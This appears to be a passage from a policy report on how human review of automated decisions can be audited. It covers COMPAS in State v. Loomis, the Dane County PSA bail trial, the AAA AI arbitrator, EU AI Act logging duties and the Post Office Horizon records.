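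The FDA has not stepped in either. Software that renews a prescription with no clinician involved can hardly meet a criterion that requires a clinician to review the basis of its advice, so on a plain reading it looks like a device. In January the agency declined to comment and said the matter fell outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said of such systems, "Maybe you could call them devices." The federal line between support and decision has little effect if the FDA doesn't act when a product crosses it.

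Utah has meanwhile gone further, announcing three more pilots in October 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In one of them, software from the company Nolla Health may issue first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor checks prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, reviews them weekly after the fact for the next 400, and then checks at least 10 percent each month. This time the company met the licensing board before it got approval. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, which makes them more independent than the Doctronic agreement required.

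## Risk scores and AI drafts before a judge or arbitrator

When software gives a judge only a risk score, it is hard to find out how much the score influenced the sentence, as a Wisconsin case from 2016 illustrates. It should still be easier than in a clinic, because a judge has to explain a sentence in open court and a higher court can review the explanation, while a doctor who follows a program's advice may never write down why. A randomised trial in Wisconsin came closer to showing how much software influences decisions. Since November 2025, software has also been drafting entire decisions for some arbitrators, including the reasons.

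### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's results from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a new violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three.

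The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process. He couldn't check its accuracy because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge. Justice Bradley's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) gives these reasons:

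- **Accuracy.** Loomis saw the same report as the judge, with 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests. He could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other evidence made the score misleading.
- **Group data.** The score would have raised a due process problem if it had determined the sentence. As one factor among several, it gave the judge more complete information.
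- **Sex.** Men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both.

Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it compared each person with others of the same sex. The court approved the program's use of sex without establishing which of them was right.

The court also barred judges from using the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply together. A judge may use the score to help assess whether supervision would be safe, but in Loomis's case ruling out probation meant sending him to prison.

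In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack tried to make the line clearer by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An auditor would struggle to apply this distinction, because a judge who relied on a score could say the same words in court as one who only considered it.

### What the warnings let anyone check

The court required written warnings in every sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score.

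| Warning | How a defendant could use it | What he still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The company has kept the method secret | Ask the judge to give the score less weight | How much each answer added to his score |
| Scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals | Explain how he differs from the group | Who is in the group |
| Some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk | Ask for caution | Whether this affected his own score |
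| The tool uses a national sample, and nobody has validated it in Wisconsin | Question whether it suits local defendants | How often it is wrong in Wisconsin |
| Northpointe designed it for prison and probation services, not sentencing | Object if the prosecutor uses it to argue for a longer sentence | Whether it made his sentence longer |

These warnings are the same for every defendant, so they give a judge reason to be careful with COMPAS in general but no way to tell whether a particular score is wrong.

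The case itself also provides some evidence that a printed warning may not achieve much. Loomis's report already carried a caution that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation. The Supreme Court took the caution as evidence that the judge knew the scores' limits.

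An appeal court can check that the report included the warnings and that the judge named other reasons, but not whether he would have imposed a shorter sentence without the score. On that question, the Supreme Court relied on the judge's statement at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same". He may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record and his lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the same sentence if COMPAS had played no part. But the judge said this only after Loomis challenged the sentence. A provisional sentence that he wrote down before looking at the scores would have been much better evidence.

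Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect defendants' due process rights. Justice Abrahamson joined the majority but was openly uncomfortable about how little the court understood COMPAS. The court had refused a brief from Northpointe, and when the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked, they got few answers. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. An appeal court would then have more to review, though it still couldn't tell whether the score had changed the sentence.

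The court's best argument is that without a score, judges and probation officers often have to rely on intuition, which nobody can inspect either, so it would be odd to reject a score just for being opaque. But this argument depends on the score being reasonably accurate, and the evidence the court cited was mixed. A New York study found COMPAS satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that the general score met the usual standard but the violence score didn't. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants in a Florida county were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as high-risk, though Northpointe disputed this.

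### The Dane County trial

A single transcript cannot show whether a score changed a decision, but researchers can find out across many cases if chance determines whether a judge sees the score. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The trial covered bail rather than sentencing and used a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

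At a first hearing, a judicial officer decides whether an arrested person can go home on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or must deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation. In a random half of hearings, the judicial officer and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA. In the other half, none of them did, but the researchers could still calculate its recommendation.

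*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
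| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Showing judges the PSA recommendation raised their agreement with it by only about 5.6 percentage points. Judges who saw it followed it in three-quarters of cases, but judges who never saw it agreed with it 70 percent of the time. Without the random comparison group, an auditor would have only the right-hand column, could not measure this effect, and might conclude that the PSA was largely deciding bail.

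The effect was larger for people with the second-highest score for new crime. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), judges gave 58 percent of this group a signature bond when they did not have the PSA and 45 percent when they did. An early analysis by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, also found tentative signs that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

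These changes had no measurable effect on outcomes. People committed new crimes in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. Danser and colleagues suggest that the PSA was poor at distinguishing risky people from safe ones in Dane County. They also estimate that the type of bond affects the behaviour of only about 5 percent of arrested people. If so, even an excellent score could have achieved little.

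Before these results were available, the county announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), that it would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the literature and also concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

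### Outcomes nobody can observe

To know whether the PSA improved decisions, researchers need to know who would have committed no new crime and attended court if released without bail. They can observe this only for people who got a signature bond. Someone in jail has little opportunity to commit a new crime or miss a court date, and someone who pays bail might have behaved differently with no money at stake. Lenders likewise can't observe whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid their loans.

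Random assignment offers a way around this. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 cases:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, stayed out of trouble | 560 | 555 |
| Released, committed a new crime | 190 | 185 |
| Given cash bail, so unknown | 250 | 260 |

Chance sorted people into the two halves, so about the same number in each, *H*, would have stayed out of trouble if released. Judges without the score imposed needless bail on *H* − 560 of them, and judges with it on *H* − 555. We don't know either number, but the second is 5 higher whatever *H* is. Mistaken releases fell by 5, so the total number of errors didn't change. In general,

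*change in errors = change in mistaken releases − change in correct releases*

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real data and found no significant difference between judges with the PSA and judges without it.

The PSA is harder to evaluate on its own because it never decided a case. When it agreed with the judge, both were right or both were wrong, so only their disagreements help compare them. In the 943 cases decided without the PSA, judges released 195 people for whom it would have recommended cash bail, and researchers could see how they behaved. Judges also imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the PSA would have recommended release, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released without cash bail.

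The researchers therefore calculated a range. Suppose 160 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. The PSA would have been wrong about those 160 and the judges about the other 35, so the PSA would have made 125 more errors. If all 89 would also have stayed out of trouble, the judges were wrong about every one of them, and the gap shrinks to 36. If none would have, it grows to 214. The judges make fewer errors in both extreme cases, so we can tell they did better without knowing what the 89 would have done. The actual method also uses data from the other half of the trial and facts about each person to narrow the range.

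On the real data, the PSA alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges imposed. But when errors are judged by missed court dates, the judges were clearly better only if needless bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release.

For new violent crime, the judges were clearly better even if both errors count equally, but this comparison may reward leniency more than good judgement. Only 5 percent of cases involved a new violent crime, so almost any cash bail counts as an error, and a judge who released everybody would probably have done better than both.

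The method also assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision, which may not always be true. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing in which the judicial officer called the case "a close call" and said, in front of the defendant, that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". A defendant who hears that the tool supported his release might behave differently, though probably not by much. For an audit, the officer's remark is more useful than the La Crosse judge's later assurance, because the officer said at the time that the case was close and that he was following the tool.

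The researchers also asked Llama 3, a 2024 language model, to decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs. It too was harsher than the judges. Newer models are much more capable, but with those inputs they would still lack what the judge hears from both lawyers.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute with a binding decision, called an award. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both sides must agree to use it, whereas Loomis had no say in whether the judge saw his score.

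National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the process:

1. The claimant uploads documents and legal sources. The software writes descriptions of them, which the claimant can edit. The other side then files its response.
2. The software prepares a list for checking conflicts of interest, and the parties confirm it. AAA assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either side can object.
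3. The software summarises the case. Both parties check the summary and comment on it.
4. The arbitrator reviews the summary and the comments and confirms the structure for the legal analysis.
5. The software analyses the claims and drafts an award.
6. The arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the result, revises them if necessary, and issues the award.

AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business, and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*. Andrew Barton, the AAA vice president in charge of it, said in Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* that a human "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award".

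The third step is a good safeguard because the parties are opponents. Suppose a contractor claims $80,000 for extra work, and the owner replies that she never approved it in writing. If the summary leaves out her site manager's email approving the work, the contractor will point this out. But as AAA outlines the process in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties check only the summary, not the draft award. If the software includes the email but misreads the contract's rule on approval, the arbitrator has to catch the error. This matters because American courts rarely overturn an award for a mistake of fact or law.

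In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er observes that the arbitrator's job changes from deciding afresh to assessing reasoning written by a machine. He expects some losing parties to argue that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision has already set aside an award because of too much reliance on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without obvious signs such as invented facts or cases.

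The public figures so far are mostly AAA's own and concern speed and cost. The American Arbitration Association (2025) claims savings of at least 35 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. According to Akin Gump, it also projects 30 to 45 days for a typical case instead of 60 to 75, a much larger time saving of 40 to 50 percent. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026) reports that the system has processed its first official case, but the article was partly produced by AI and is weak evidence. To judge the human review, an outsider would need to know how many awards arbitrators have issued using the system and how often they changed its draft.

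### A number and a finished text

| | Risk score | AI draft award |
|---|---|---|
| What the person receives | A number or recommendation, among other evidence | A result with complete reasons |
| Work needed to reject it | Little, since the judge has to give reasons anyway | Rewriting the reasons and perhaps the result |
| Who writes the reasons | The judge | The software, with the arbitrator's changes |
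| What a good record can establish | Whether the judge saw and mentioned the score | Every change the arbitrator made, if AAA keeps the draft |
| What remains unknown | Whether the score changed the decision | What the arbitrator would have decided alone |

The Wisconsin court treated the judge's explanation as evidence that he had thought for himself. An arbitrator's explanation is much weaker evidence when software wrote the first version, because an arbitrator who checked every document and agreed with the draft would sign the same text as one who barely read it. Disagreeing with the draft also takes extra work, which uses up some of the time the system is supposed to save.

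A draft leaves a better record than a score. If AAA keeps each draft with the signed award, an auditor can count how often arbitrators changed the winner, the amount or only the wording. A low rate of changes would be as ambiguous as a low override rate. AAA could learn more by copying the Dane County design. With the parties' consent, arbitrators in a random half of cases would choose the winner and the amount before seeing a draft, and AAA could compare their awards with those in the other half. This would measure the draft's influence but not its quality, because there is no later event to check an award against, such as a new arrest after a release. To measure quality, AAA would need other arbitrators to decide some of the same cases blind.

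In March 2026 AAA also announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction before it files a case. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the AI arbitrator and suggests that parties use it for a trial run. A party with enough money could test 20 versions of its argument and file the one that did best, and the arbitrator would see only that version. If AAA allowed it, auditors could submit the same dispute 50 times, or reword one side's statement without changing the facts, and check whether the predicted winner changed.

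## The event log that the EU AI Act requires

Auditors can compare an arbitrator's award with the software's draft only if the American Arbitration Association chooses to keep the drafts. The EU AI Act of 2024, by contrast, will soon require developers of many systems used in the European Union to build in record-keeping. The Act regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate machinery, and its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as "high-risk". It divides those duties between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. In consumer lending these might be a software company and a bank, or the bank might be both.

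The duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as some medical devices.

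Some systems may never have to comply. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the duties don't apply to systems that financial institutions put into service before the start date, unless the design later changes significantly. A bank that launches a scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could still be using it to refuse applicants in 2030 without keeping an event log.

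### From the first entry to the explanation

The table follows a record from the moment the system makes it to the moment someone affected asks for an explanation.

| Step | Article | Who owes the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Instructions | 13 | Provider | Explain how to interpret the output and, where relevant, how to collect, store and read the logs |
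| Human oversight | 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Provider: let a person understand, disregard or reverse the output. Deployer: assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Retention | 19 and 26 | Each, for the logs it controls | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Authorities' access | 21 | Provider | Give authorities the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request |
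| Monitoring | 26 and 72 | Deployer and provider | Deployer: watch the system in use and inform the provider of problems. Provider: collect and analyse data on its performance |
| Serious incidents | 26 and 73 | Deployer and provider | Deployer: inform the provider and the authorities. Provider: report to the authorities, usually within 15 days |
| Explanation | 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected |

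The European Commission's *Article 12* is vague about what the log must contain. For most systems, it states only three purposes. The log must help people identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage. These logs must record at least:

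- when each use started and ended
- the reference database the system searched
- the input data that produced a match
- the people who verified the result.

An auditor can check a face recognition log against this list. The provider of a credit model has to work out which events serve the three purposes, and two providers could lawfully reach different answers. Lawmakers had some reason to leave this open, because a list that suits credit scoring would not suit exam grading, but they could have written a separate list for each use, as they did for face recognition.

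Article 14 requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a bank to measure how many errors its officers catch.

The provider's monitoring under Article 72 depends partly on data from deployers. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start. The Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template.

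A "serious incident" under Article 73 includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A credit model that unlawfully discriminates could therefore count. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This helps with replay because a quick repair could otherwise destroy the version that caused the harm.

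The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when software did not make the decision alone. Someone who asks for an explanation does not get the log itself. Deployers must also tell people when such a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

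The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. Borrowers will mostly rely on the Consumer Credit Directive, so Article 86 will matter more to people refused a job or life insurance.

Article 86 may also leave a gap when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe a credit agency as the deployer of its scoring system and the company that receives the score as a third party. Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer", but if a phone company refuses a contract based on the score, the decision comes from the third party. Read literally, the article might give the customer no right against either company. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating the score itself as a decision, and a court might do the same for Article 86.

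### What the draft standards add

Providers can look to two technical standards, both in preparation, for the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that connects logging to the Act. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the first had reached its final draft and the second had gone out for formal comment. He says the work was deliberately divided so that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one fits it to the law.

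The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, which would leave providers about six months to apply it. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that providers who follow it meet the matching requirements of the Act.

The European draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't occur. Recording such omissions could be valuable in an audit of human review. If a bank's procedure requires an officer to open the payslip before refusing a loan, her failure to open it is an event that the system could log. An ordinary log would show only the refusal, so an investigator would have to notice the missing entry.

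Its definition of traceability is less helpful to people who want to contest a decision. For the purposes of Article 12, traceability means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning and verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without showing why the system rated one applicant as risky, because the aim is to check the product. That is reasonable for a product safety law, but a bank that expects complaints will need to record more.

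Under the draft, providers must also decide how much traceability a system needs based on the harm it could do. If the harm is irreversible, they must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association, outlines the 2025 draft of the international standard. Under the draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight all trigger log entries. In lending, these might be the model producing a score, a check finding an implausible income, and an officer rejecting a recommendation.

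The information to record includes error codes, error severity, recovery attempts, times, the component involved and, where privacy permits, the user's identity. Much of this helps engineers diagnose faults such as crashes, but many rejected applicants complain about a system that worked as its developers intended.

An annex contains an information model, which is a sample structure for log data that providers can adapt. The standard doesn't impose a fixed format, so an auditor comparing two banks may have to convert one bank's log to the other's format.

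### Decision support is still high-risk

A credit model remains high-risk under the AI Act even if a loan officer is involved in the decision, although that involvement can take the decision outside the UK's safeguards for automated decisions. The European Commission explains that the classification depends on the use the provider intends, so a provider can't avoid it by requiring a person to approve every output. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

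Annex III therefore covers several kinds of decision support. It lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, and systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It also lists systems that assist judges in researching and interpreting facts and law or in applying the law to the facts, and systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. An AI arbitrator like the American one would probably be high-risk in Europe even though a person signs each award.

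The draft guidelines leave out some nearby uses:

- Software that only sets the price of a loan is outside the credit category, although a system that both assesses the borrower and sets the price is covered.
- Software whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud is also outside it, even if the bank uses its output when it assesses the borrower. A false fraud warning could therefore contribute to a refusal without the Act requiring a log of the warning.
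- Health insurance software that checks whether a claim is valid or how much to pay is outside the insurance category.

The last exclusion matters for tools such as nH Predict. A private insurer in Europe could use one to help decide when to stop paying for nursing home care, and the insurance category would not require a log. If a public authority used the same tool to decide who gets care, the effect on the patient would be the same, but the tool would probably be high-risk, because Annex III separately covers essential public benefits and services, including healthcare.

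The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give a final interpretation of the Act.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence decisions. Under Article 6(3), it has to meet at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates.
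2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by making a text clearer without changing its conclusion.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their finances, health or behaviour. Credit scoring is almost by definition profiling, so a provider can't exempt a scoring model by describing it as preparation for an officer's decision.

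This exception can also affect tools that audit human reviewers. Software that finds inconsistencies in past decisions may qualify for the exemption under the third condition. But in one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for departures from a company's hiring patterns loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling. Software that a bank uses to judge which loan officers rely too heavily on a model could lose the exemption for the same reason.

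Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments reduced the information they must register. Authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### A tool that summarises a loan file

The draft guidelines have no example of a tool that summarises loan files for a bank officer, but they do discuss one that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. That tool qualifies for the exemption because it only summarises, and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. By the same reasoning, whether a loan-file tool qualifies depends on whether it only summarises and whether its summary goes to an officer who must review the relevant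 information in the file before deciding.

| What the tool does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "Monthly income 3,100, rent 900, one missed payment in May", and the officer must review the file | Exempt | It restates facts that she checks |
| Labels some documents "less useful" | High-risk | It makes a value judgement about the evidence |
| Writes "The applicant appears financially stretched" | High-risk | It evaluates her economic situation, which is profiling |
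| Writes "Recommend refusal" | High-risk | It gives a specific recommendation |
| Sends its summary to the bank's scoring model | High-risk | It is part of a larger system that influences the decision |

A tool's place in the first row is less certain than it looks, because reducing 40 pages to one means leaving things out. If the summary includes the missed payment but omits a letter explaining that the applicant was in hospital that month, it affects the case even without evaluative language. A language model may also write "one missed payment" in one summary and "a history of payment problems" in the next. The second wording would move the tool from the first row towards the third.

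The exemption therefore depends heavily on the officer reading the file, yet the bank bought the tool to save her time. As with the FDA's test for medical software, the classification depends on what the developer intends, so a provider could write "always consult the full file" in its instructions and claim the exemption even if few officers do so. The draft guidelines make this somewhat harder because sales material also counts, and an advertisement promising "decisions in 30 seconds" would be hard to reconcile with an officer reading 40 pages.

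If the tool is exempt, the Act's logging duties don't apply to it, and the applicant can't use Article 86 on the basis of the summary alone. A careful bank would still save each summary with the decision record. Otherwise an investigator would find the hospital letter in the file and reasonably but wrongly assume the officer had seen it. A randomised trial like Dane County's would show whether the summaries influence the officers' decisions.

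### One application, from input to override

In this invented example from March 2028, a woman applies for a loan with a monthly income of 3,100, and the bank's system reads it as 310. The table shows what triggers each log entry under the draft international standard and which article the entry would serve.

| Time | Log entry | Trigger | Duty it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Application 1047 arrives: monthly income 310, no missed payments, six years of credit history | Operation | Traceability (12), explanation (86) |
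| 10:02:12 | Warning: income below the range in the test data | Automated monitoring | Identifying risks (12), provider's monitoring (72) |
| 10:02:13 | Model version 5.0 estimates a 14.6 percent risk of default. Cut-off 8 percent. Recommendation: refuse | Operation | Traceability (12), provider's monitoring (72), explanation (86) |
| 10:02:14 | Screen shows the officer the warning and the main reason, low income | Operation | Interpreting the output (13 and 14), explanation (86) |
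| 10:20:40 | Officer 31 opens the file, then the payslip | Human oversight | Oversight (14 and 26) |
| 10:24:05 | Officer 31 rejects the recommendation and approves the loan. Reason: payslip shows 3,100 | Human oversight | Power to override (14), deployer's monitoring (26) |
| 10:31:00 | Bank reports the misread income to the provider | Human oversight | Deployer's monitoring (26), provider's monitoring (72) |

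Whoever controls these entries must keep them for at least six months under Article 19 or 26. If the provider hosts the system, an authority can obtain them from the provider under Article 21. Article 73 doesn't apply to this application, because the officer caught the error and the woman got her loan. It might apply if the bank later found that the system regularly misread foreign payslips and had refused hundreds of migrants, since that could be unlawful discrimination.

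This log is probably fuller than the Act requires. Article 12 doesn't mention the cut-off, the version number or the officer's reason. A provider could argue that a shorter log, containing the warning, the output and a note that someone overrode the output, is enough to monitor the system. An investigator with only that log would know that officer 31 disagreed with the model, but not that a missing zero was the cause, and the provider might never fix the fault.

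The extra detail would matter more if the officer had accepted the recommendation. The full log would then show that the officer refused the loan without opening the payslip, despite a warning about the income. The bank could tell the applicant that the system recommended refusal because it recorded her income as 310, and she could correct the figure immediately. If the bank told her only that the reason was "low income", she might think it wanted richer customers.

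### How long to keep the log

Keeping logs for six months gives a provider enough time to notice that a new version is producing strange results, but it is often too short for someone who wants to challenge a decision. In Germany, most civil claims expire three years after the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it. An applicant refused in January 2028 could usually sue until the end of 2031, and discrimination can take even longer to discover. But the bank might have deleted the log in July 2028, almost three and a half years before her deadline.

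Article 18 requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market. An investigator in 2031 could therefore still read how the provider designed and tested the model, but might not be able to find out what the model did with the applicant's file.

The European draft standard's rule on irreversible harm might require logs to be kept longer in some cases, but it is unclear whether the rule would cover a refused loan. The applicant could borrow elsewhere a month later, but by then someone else may have bought the house she wanted.

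Companies can't keep everything forever, because the GDPR lets them collect only the personal data they need for a purpose and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The AI Act's minimum retention period also doesn't apply where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A log of credit decisions contains people's incomes and debts, and a leak years later could harm applicants who never had a complaint. The log also records what employees do minute by minute, which an employer could misuse.

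Storage costs are a weak reason to delete these logs early. If a bank handles 50,000 applications a year and each produces eight entries of about one kilobyte, the log grows by roughly 400 megabytes a year.

The GDPR can justify longer retention, because the right to erasure does not cover data needed for a legal claim. A bank could keep the inputs, model version, output, reasons and final action for each decision until the time limit for claims has passed, and restrict who can open them. Unless someone complains, it could keep the record of every page the officer opened for a much shorter time, and after that keep only a note of whether she looked at the original documents. For comparisons between groups over many years, it could remove names and addresses and store income in bands. This makes people harder to identify, but a rare combination of details may still identify someone.

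According to VDE, the draft international standard takes a similar approach and reserves long-term storage for logs that regulation or legal purposes require. Articles 19 and 26 require banks and other financial institutions to keep these logs as part of the documentation they already keep under EU financial services law, which may require a longer period. A landlord who uses a high-risk system to score tenants is not covered by this rule, so he could delete his log after six months unless another law requires him to keep it.

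## Whether the record can be trusted: the Post Office Horizon case and tamper-evident logs

A bank can keep its log for ten years and still have poor evidence if staff can change the entries, or if nobody opens the log when a customer complains. Both problems arose at the British Post Office, which used records from its Horizon system to prosecute people who ran its branches. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, but anyone who investigates an AI decision also depends on records that somebody else made and stored, and those can fail in the same ways.

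### What Horizon recorded, and what the Post Office used

The Post Office introduced Horizon in 2000, and the technology company Fujitsu ran it. Subpostmasters, who run local branches under contract, used it for everything from stamps to bill payments. Every four or five weeks they counted their cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own total. A subpostmaster whose till was less than £150 short had to put in the missing money. For a larger shortfall, she could ask for time to pay. She couldn't record a dispute in Horizon, because its designers had deliberately left out a button for that.

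Courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. The Post Office brought private prosecutions, so it was both the alleged victim and the prosecutor.

In December 2019 the High Court ruled on Horizon's reliability in a lawsuit by a group of subpostmasters. Mr Justice Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) describes two kinds of records. Fujitsu kept the *audit data*, a full record of activity in each branch, down to the keystrokes. Fujitsu's software was supposed to write each entry once and never change it. The Post Office had its own *management data*, mainly in a system called Credence, which didn't capture every keystroke. In 2011 the accountants Ernst & Young found that some Credence users could change the system's reports without a documented request, test or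 approval.

The Post Office normally relied on the management data. At a branch in Lepton in October 2012, Credence recorded the subpostmaster as having reversed a customer's £76.09 bill payment. He repaid the money when the Post Office told him to, but he denied reversing the payment and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer later checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was right. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request for audit data above a yearly allowance, so checking could have cost more than the sum in dispute.

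As prosecutor, the Post Office could have requested the audit data for every defendant. Fraser saw no good reason for its reluctance to consult this data in serious disputes, and he said these "without doubt" included criminal cases. Some internal documents suggested the fees for the data had discouraged requests. Subpostmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and had to print them on till rolls. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office knew of bugs that it did not disclose to the people it prosecuted.

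The audit data had flaws too. The trial heard about gaps and duplicate entries in the audit store, although the Post Office's own expert called the data the "gold standard" for branch accounts.

### How Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts

Fujitsu's support staff could insert, edit and delete transactions in a branch's accounts from their own offices, without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. This was hotly disputed before the trial, but Fujitsu's witnesses then accepted the account of a former employee, Richard Roll. Horizon's chief architect also confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

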